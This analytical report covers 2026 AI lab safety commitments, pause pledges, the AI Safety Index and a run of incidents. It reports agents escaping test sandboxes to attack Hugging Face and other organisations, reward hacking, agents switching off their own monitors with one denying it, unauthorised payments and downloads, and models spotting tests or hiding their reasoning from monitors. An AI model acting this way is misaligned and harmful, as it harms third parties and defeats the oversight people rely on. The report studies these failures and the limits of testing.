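Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could continue developing a model only if working safeguards brought the risk down to "high" or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI instead promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

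Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure, points out that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 leaves out the promise to halt. OpenAI still makes that promise in an older document, but the coalition says that only breaches of the newer framework expose the company to penalties in California. The promise is therefore harder to enforce than if the newer framework included it. Whether OpenAI has already broken Californian law is a separate dispute.

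Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions. By February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. The reviewers want it to reverse this "backsliding". They also found it unclear who inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

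From the start, Meta's promise has covered only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it does not apply if a rival's model could enable the same one. The reviewers' recommendations to Meta focus on measurable thresholds and an audit mechanism.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed slowing or pausing under some conditions. The Index objects that none committed to going first, and that they did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Conditional promises of this kind can work. But if two companies each promise to stop if the other does, they can keep those promises by both stopping or by both carrying on, so the outcome depends on whether each can see that the other has stopped.

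### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI then paused by itself twice. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

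On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold, but Astra training that met the new security rules continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns. According to Not For Private Gain, the largest run restarted on 28 August.

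It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development". OpenAI could argue that the promise never took effect, because it had not found a Critical ability but had only been unable to rule one out. If the promise did take effect, OpenAI did not halt all development. It did define new security requirements during those weeks, which might satisfy a literal reading of the framework, but it had not published a Critical standard to compare them with. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it had promised to set out in an updated framework before any model reached the Critical level.

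The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed the incident in which an agent in training reached the internet. OpenAI's commitment to halt depends on a model's capabilities, and its framework doesn't mention containment failures, so the company did more than it had promised. This is decent evidence that its leaders will accept some delay for safety.

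The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's argument that stopping alone is self-defeating. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work alone, twice, and remained one of the leading developers. But pauses of two weeks and eleven days are weak evidence of what would happen in a six-month pause, when a company could lose its lead. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and notes that neither company was stopping altogether.

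Outsiders could verify very little of this. They could read the announcements and see when models came out, but a late release has many possible causes. OpenAI announced the two-week August pause only after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could have monitored it. Electricity use wouldn't have confirmed the pause either, since a company that pauses one job can run another on the same chips. An auditor would need OpenAI's own records of which jobs ran, on which models and when. Those records must exist in some form, because OpenAI has to track jobs to stop them. An auditor could therefore check a future pause if the company gave them access.

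### The AI Safety Index

The Index is the most thorough attempt to grade the companies' overall conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes it twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A to F. Each reviewer covered the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas, counting a C as 2.0 and a B as 3.0.

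| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety", the part of the Index closest to the dispute over control, covers a company's plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people, along with its research and internal monitoring. No company scored above D+ in this area, and the reviewers called the efforts so far "entirely inadequate".

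The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point. The evidence also predates OpenAI's pauses and the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer, so the grades reflect neither.

The publisher, an institute that runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation, is not neutral. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, quotes its president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which the institute promotes, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

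Several reviewers also hold strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* names Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj as sharing significant concerns about advanced AI. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. That may well be true of their finances, but campaigners can have a non-financial stake in the result.

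A severe panel would probably give every company lower grades, so this bias should affect the companies' ranking less than their grades. An F on existential safety means that a company failed to satisfy these strict reviewers. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

A different weakness of the ranking is that it rewards disclosure. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that wrote excellent policies and ignored them could therefore score well. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open models, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That may explain part of Mistral's score, but not why it got an F for its safety framework despite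 having signed the Seoul commitments.

Companies can also get credit in the Index for statements that require nothing of them. Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive signed the call to ban superintelligence. Z.ai had still not published a framework seven months later, and it got an F for existential safety.

### What OpenAI promised when it restructured

When OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and it made 20 concessions to them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the Californian side of the agreement. Because the memorandum is a signed agreement with a public official, OpenAI cannot change it simply by publishing a new version, as it can with a safety framework.

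Claims Journal (2026) explains that a public benefit corporation must consider society as well as its shareholders, but its board decides how to weigh them. The most important concession removes that freedom on safety and security, where the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also require precautions, including halting a release.

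OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the company's new structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

By September 2026 the coalition was more worried. It judged OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 concessions and presumably compliant on eight more, for which there was little public evidence either way. It rated one partly met and one uncertain, and two were not yet due. It called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the remaining three but did not find that the company had definitely broken any of them, even though the assessment was written by opponents. Two of its five authors work for Encode, so the assessment is also not fully independent of the Index.

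The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee. He said in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. This shows that the committee has some influence, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

The critics mainly doubt whether the committee has the capacity to oversee the company. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them. Kolter was also the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second such director by late October 2026.

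The promise that directors will consider only the mission is hard to check because it concerns their reasons. The coalition calls OpenAI potentially noncompliant with this promise, citing the July breach and other incidents. Those incidents are weak evidence, since directors who cared only about safety could still have overseen a company that made mistakes. Board minutes and a record of what the safety committee knew before the breach would be much better evidence. The attorneys general are in the best position to ask for both, since OpenAI's leaders have to meet them regularly and the agreement lets the attorneys general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Nothing about those meetings is public.

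## What incidents and internal use reveal

Outsiders can't read a company's board minutes, but when a model breaks into someone else's computer, the victim may find traces of it. Unlike written commitments, the incidents of 2026 therefore show how some of the companies' safeguards performed against models that were getting past them.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI's July test was meant to measure how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the safeguards it uses on its public products were "intentionally not enabled" for the test, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

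Agents stuck on the hardest tasks began exchanging messages through an internal service they shared. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

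The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating. They believed the scoring software would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version didn't. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part.

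OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. An agent first left a note for others on 12 May, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the shared service in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. They had the service rebuilt, which incidentally erased the message board, and the tests resumed. On 8 July, the day OpenAI says the rebuild was completed, agents regained internet access and set up a new board. OpenAI hadn't corrected the problem because it had interrupted the agents without understanding what they were doing.

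Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company made the connection on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test runs and lock away the main model involved. The incident was therefore not a full loss of control, although for 11 days after the rebuild, nobody who could have stopped the agents knew there was a problem. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

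### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest case was from April.

Claude models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, they came across real systems on the internet and mistook them for part of the exercise. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one model got into a working database, another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

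Anthropic suspended its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. Those two break-ins might never have been discovered if Anthropic hadn't searched for them.

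Claude's behaviour looks more like a mistake about where the exercise ended than like that of the OpenAI agents who doubted they had permission. But Anthropic's case is nearly as worrying for containment, because its models could reach the real internet during tests that should have been sealed off, and for about three months the company didn't know that any of them had done so.

### Nineteen cases and a disclosure policy

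On 4 September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported OpenAI's next incident, in which AI agents made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

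OpenAI released the policy on 16 September and disclosed six more incidents with it. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe how the policy works in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, especially those involving other organisations. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish a case can appeal to senior leaders.

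This is better than having no policy, but the deadlines only limit how long OpenAI can take over a case it has already found, and finding the case has often taken longer. The slowest track also covers most of the incidents that affected people outside OpenAI, who most urgently need to know. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would help these people if it did so routinely.

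*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September, so for about three months officials had no reason to look for damage or fix the vulnerability. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

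OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another case, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, on the grounds that the money was "effectively abandoned".

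Four days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told, for a different job, not to send messages. OpenAI found the other case on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitor to match another program, then told the user that it had not removed it.

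OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, where an agent follows instructions too zealously, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they didn't overlook them. OpenAI could test its suggestion by giving agents similar jobs in which a monitor and an unrelated component obstruct the work equally. If agents remove both equally often, they are probably careless. If they remove the monitor more often, something about being monitored is influencing them. Until the cause is known, the false denial is more troubling, because it would have misled a programmer who relied on the agent's report.

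| Case | Began | Company noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and Hugging Face attack | 12 May | Late May (one team); 19 July (security alert) | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| OpenAI agent in training gets online | 20 September | Within about 12 minutes | By 26 September |
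| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | 3 October | 6 October (later case) | 20 October |

The delays in detection appear to shrink over the year, and better monitoring is probably part of the reason. But a list drawn up in October can't include an October incident that isn't found until January, so recent delays will always look short and recent months will look quiet. Someone will have to count the incidents from autumn 2026 again a year later to tell whether detection has really improved.

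### Broken assurances or problems caught

Critics take the incidents as proof that the companies' assurances were false. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July, and had described the test environment as "highly isolated". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and reports that researchers think stronger security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI tightened its containment in August, but an agent in training still reached the internet in September.

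The developers describe problems that they caught, disclosed and fixed. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed. He attributed the problems partly to models improving faster than OpenAI expected and partly to things the company could have done better. Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. That would make the problem look more fixable, but it would also mean that some of the world's best-funded AI companies had not taken them.

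OpenAI also has evidence that its safeguards work when it uses them. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises its surroundings, and found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that system's ability to recognise such behaviour after studying the attack, so the system it had in early July might have done worse.

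Safeguards on public products do not prevent all harm either. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. OpenAI had warned of such risks.

"Caught, disclosed and fixed" accurately describes only some of the cases. Hugging Face caught the attack on its servers before OpenAI did, and outside researchers disclosed the wiki incident. The September escape suggests that OpenAI had not fixed containment, although its monitors raised the alarm far sooner than in July. Critics are right that particular assurances failed, but this doesn't show that every assurance is false. A sandbox failure, for example, is little evidence of whether OpenAI can halt a job that it has decided to stop.

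Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, holds both views. He praised OpenAI for pausing one model's internal deployment to build new safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. But he considers a model fundamentally misaligned if it evades its restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task, and he regards catching it as one useful layer of defence.

### Why the number of cases settles little

OpenAI's 19 published cases could mean that its models are unusually badly behaved or that the company is unusually open. The number of cases a company publishes is the product of four quantities:

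$$\text{published cases} = N \times r \times d \times p$$

Here *N* is the number of times the company runs its agents, *r* is the share of runs that go seriously wrong, *d* is the share of those failures the company detects, and *p* is the share of detected failures it publishes. The public wants to know *r* but usually sees only the product of all four, which is the number of published failures.

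Suppose one company runs its agents 100 million times and 1 run in 2 million goes wrong, causing 50 failures. It detects half of them and publishes 80 per cent of those, so the public hears of 20. A second company runs its agents 20 million times and 1 run in 200,000 goes wrong, causing 100 failures. It detects a tenth of them and publishes a fifth of those, so the public hears of two. The first company appears ten times worse, although its agents fail a tenth as often. If customers or regulators punish companies by the number of published cases, the easiest way for a company to improve its record is to stop looking for failures.

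It is unclear even what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack counts as one, although 700 agents took part. Anthropic's three incidents came from six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

Anthropic published the number of test runs it reviewed, which Willison (2026) quotes as 141,006. About 1 run in 23,500 led to a break-in. The most informative rate would count only the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. If that was true of only 1 run in 100, the rate among those runs was about 1 in 235. Readers can't calculate the actual rate among those runs from Anthropic's published total.

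OpenAI gave figures for its staff's use of coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the company's monitors reviewed tens of millions of interactions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in roughly five months, with none at the highest level. If there were 20 million interactions, that is about 1 moderate alert in 20,000. But the attack in July came from test runs that OpenAI's monitors did not cover, so the low alert rate in monitored work gave no warning of it. Alerts also aren't confirmed failures, and OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, cautions that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

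Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids some of these difficulties. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra behaves the same way in real work, this is good evidence that it is better behaved per task. But the total number of failures would still rise by 50 per cent if the rate halved while OpenAI's staff used agents three times as much.

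### Behind the companies' doors

These missing figures matter most for internal deployment, because the public can't observe it. A customer may notice when a released model deletes a database, but if the same thing happens on a developer's own computers, outsiders depend on the developer to tell them.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at GovAI, discussed the internal use of AI models at a briefing on 29 September. They had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so they are not hostile outsiders. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but did not name one. He also suggested that the tests companies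 publish before releasing a model may not represent how they had been using it themselves.

OpenAI said it switched off its public safeguards for the July test, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was running without the monitoring used on public versions when it broke into the three organisations. Removing some safeguards makes sense in such a test, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to. But that doesn't justify removing monitoring, since a monitor that only watches and alerts staff doesn't change the model's ability. Without one, containing the agents depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

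OpenAI has since required monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers any work with tools. The October cases show that compliance with such a rule needs checking. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. A company could look for such gaps by comparing the jobs that ran with the jobs its monitors received, but outsiders don't have either list.

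Some employees, who can see some of what the public can't, are worried. When Astra was released, Transformer, an AI news publication, noted that two OpenAI employees had publicly described themselves as "deeply" and "very" worried about developments related to the model. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

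These doubts deserve more weight than a typical outsider's, because the employees work close to the models and many would presumably profit if their company did well. But here, too, we don't know what share of employees "many" represents. Worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and someone who works on one part of a model may know little about the safeguards on the rest. An anonymous survey of everyone with access to the strongest models would be more informative, especially if they were asked which failures they had seen.

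Both companies responded without issuing a denial. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff had been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and the Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's answer. The model behind the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so withholding it from the public would not have prevented the attack.

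## What safety tests can and cannot establish

Most of the agents in OpenAI's July test cheated, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they could break into software. The cheating itself is strong evidence of what they do when they are stuck and can reach the internet. Both sides in the dispute over control sometimes cite a result for a claim it supports poorly, even when it is good evidence for a different one.

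### Five kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, and a success is close to conclusive evidence that the model has the ability tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these two products, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards, took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back. In August, for example, OpenAI had not found Critical cyber abilities in Astra but could not rule them out.

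Other tests look at how a model tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a model work as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and watches for sabotage of safety research. Such tests can reveal differences between models. In one set, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6 and was more likely to produce output that misrepresented its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. But AISI tries only a limited number of scenarios, so it will miss any tendency that those scenarios don't bring out.

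In adversarial testing, people or other models try to break a safeguard. A successful attack proves that the safeguard has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this team didn't find one in the time it had, so the most useful result is often how much effort an attack took. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, an improvement of roughly 40 times. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing several hours may deter a casual attacker, but not a determined criminal or a model that can keep trying for that long.

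Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, which may show things that the model never writes down, but it is hard to know whether they have read it correctly. One way to check is to build a model whose hidden state they already know. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness*, a small study from AISI's transparency team, used models that other researchers had trained to believe they should add "type hints", optional labels in computer code, whenever someone was evaluating them. Extra type hints therefore showed that a model had recognised a test, even when its written reasoning never mentioned one. A tool for reading internal activity should detect the same recognition. Passing that check would be encouraging, but a habit that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

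Records of what models have already done are less artificial than tests, but someone has to search them, and a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth break-in, from January, in that set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

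That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak check on the search. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 1 time in 16. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like. A company could measure its miss rate better by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

### How much a clean record rules out

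The failures that matter most may be so rare that testers have never seen one. There is a simple way to work out what a clean record says about them. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

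$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a system would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure in the original 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 1,000, and two would raise it to about 6.3 in 1,000.

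Small tests are much better at revealing a common problem than at ruling out a rare one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10 to 36 per cent, but even 10 per cent is far too high. If the model had stayed within the exercise in all 43 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7 per cent.

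The 3/*n* rule can set the upper bound on the failure rate too low because it assumes independent trials. If a tester runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, the 1,000 trials provide little more information than 20 would. The upper bound is then about 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles.

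The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of an AI agent that handles a charity's donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. This result directly establishes that no leak occurred in those tests and that the agent passed the test suite. To conclude that the agent will not leak in use, one also needs evidence that real requests will be like the test requests. To conclude that it cannot leak, one needs something other than testing, such as removing its access to the records. The same gap between test and use weakens the argument from results on weaker systems to conclusions about stronger ones.

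### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines the assumption that tests resemble real use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a fake environment's data or tools can reveal that it is a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

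Bayes' rule shows how much less a pass tells a tester when models can recognise tests. In this example, the tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to be controllable or uncontrollable. A controllable model passes a behaviour test 95 per cent of the time, with occasional innocent mistakes. An uncontrollable model that never noticed tests might pass 30 per cent of the time, so a pass would raise the tester's confidence that the model is controllable from 50 per cent to 76. An uncontrollable model that usually recognises tests and behaves well in them might pass 80 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the tester's confidence only to 54 per cent, the same small increase that a company's announcement that it could control its next model produced for the listener in the earlier example.

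A failure would still lower the tester's confidence that the model is controllable from 50 per cent to 20, because uncontrollable models fail four times as often as controllable ones.

Running more tests may not make a tester more confident that a model is controllable, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. Suppose the tester starts out 50 per cent confident. If each test were a fresh chance to expose an uncontrollable model, ten passes would raise that to about 85 per cent. But if four in five uncontrollable models recognised and passed every test, and the rest failed every time, 80 per cent of uncontrollable models would pass all ten. Only 60 per cent of controllable models would do so, because they sometimes fail by mistake. Ten passes would then lower the tester's confidence to about 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real models don't divide so neatly,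 but a perfect record can be a reason to check whether a model can detect when it is being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the exercise. A developer might argue that the model thought these people were simulated and would have behaved better had it known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in simulated copies of the original test, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

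The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can reason its way to believing that real people are simulated could do the same outside a test. It also means that evaluation awareness can make models seem either better or worse than they are, so testers can't correct for it by assuming that models are worse than they look.

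Written reasoning has been the easiest place to look for this kind of thinking, but models increasingly don't need to write it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result for any earlier model was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI tells them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without being told to.

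*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, says that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than expected. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident as three parts of oversight. All three often use the model's written reasoning, so a model that plans without writing could weaken all of them.

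Tests are still useful, and testers can improve them by building more realistic scenarios, comparing results with records of real work, and looking for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. They can also allow for error. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires them to minimise the risk of models deliberately underperforming in evaluations, and to include safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Such margins are sensible, but nobody will know how large they should be until someone measures how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

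### Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The rating concerns what the model might do by itself and excludes criminal misuse.

In June Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low" and corrected a summary that had said only "low". By September it had raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents in the cyber tests. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating, as did the assessment of Mythos 5.2.

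The best evidence of improvement comes from a sandbox that Anthropic deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Yet Mythos 5 originally had a safer label than Mythos 5.2, which is labelled "low". This suggests that the label depends on Anthropic's confidence as well as on how the model behaves, though "low" may still be right for Mythos 5.2.

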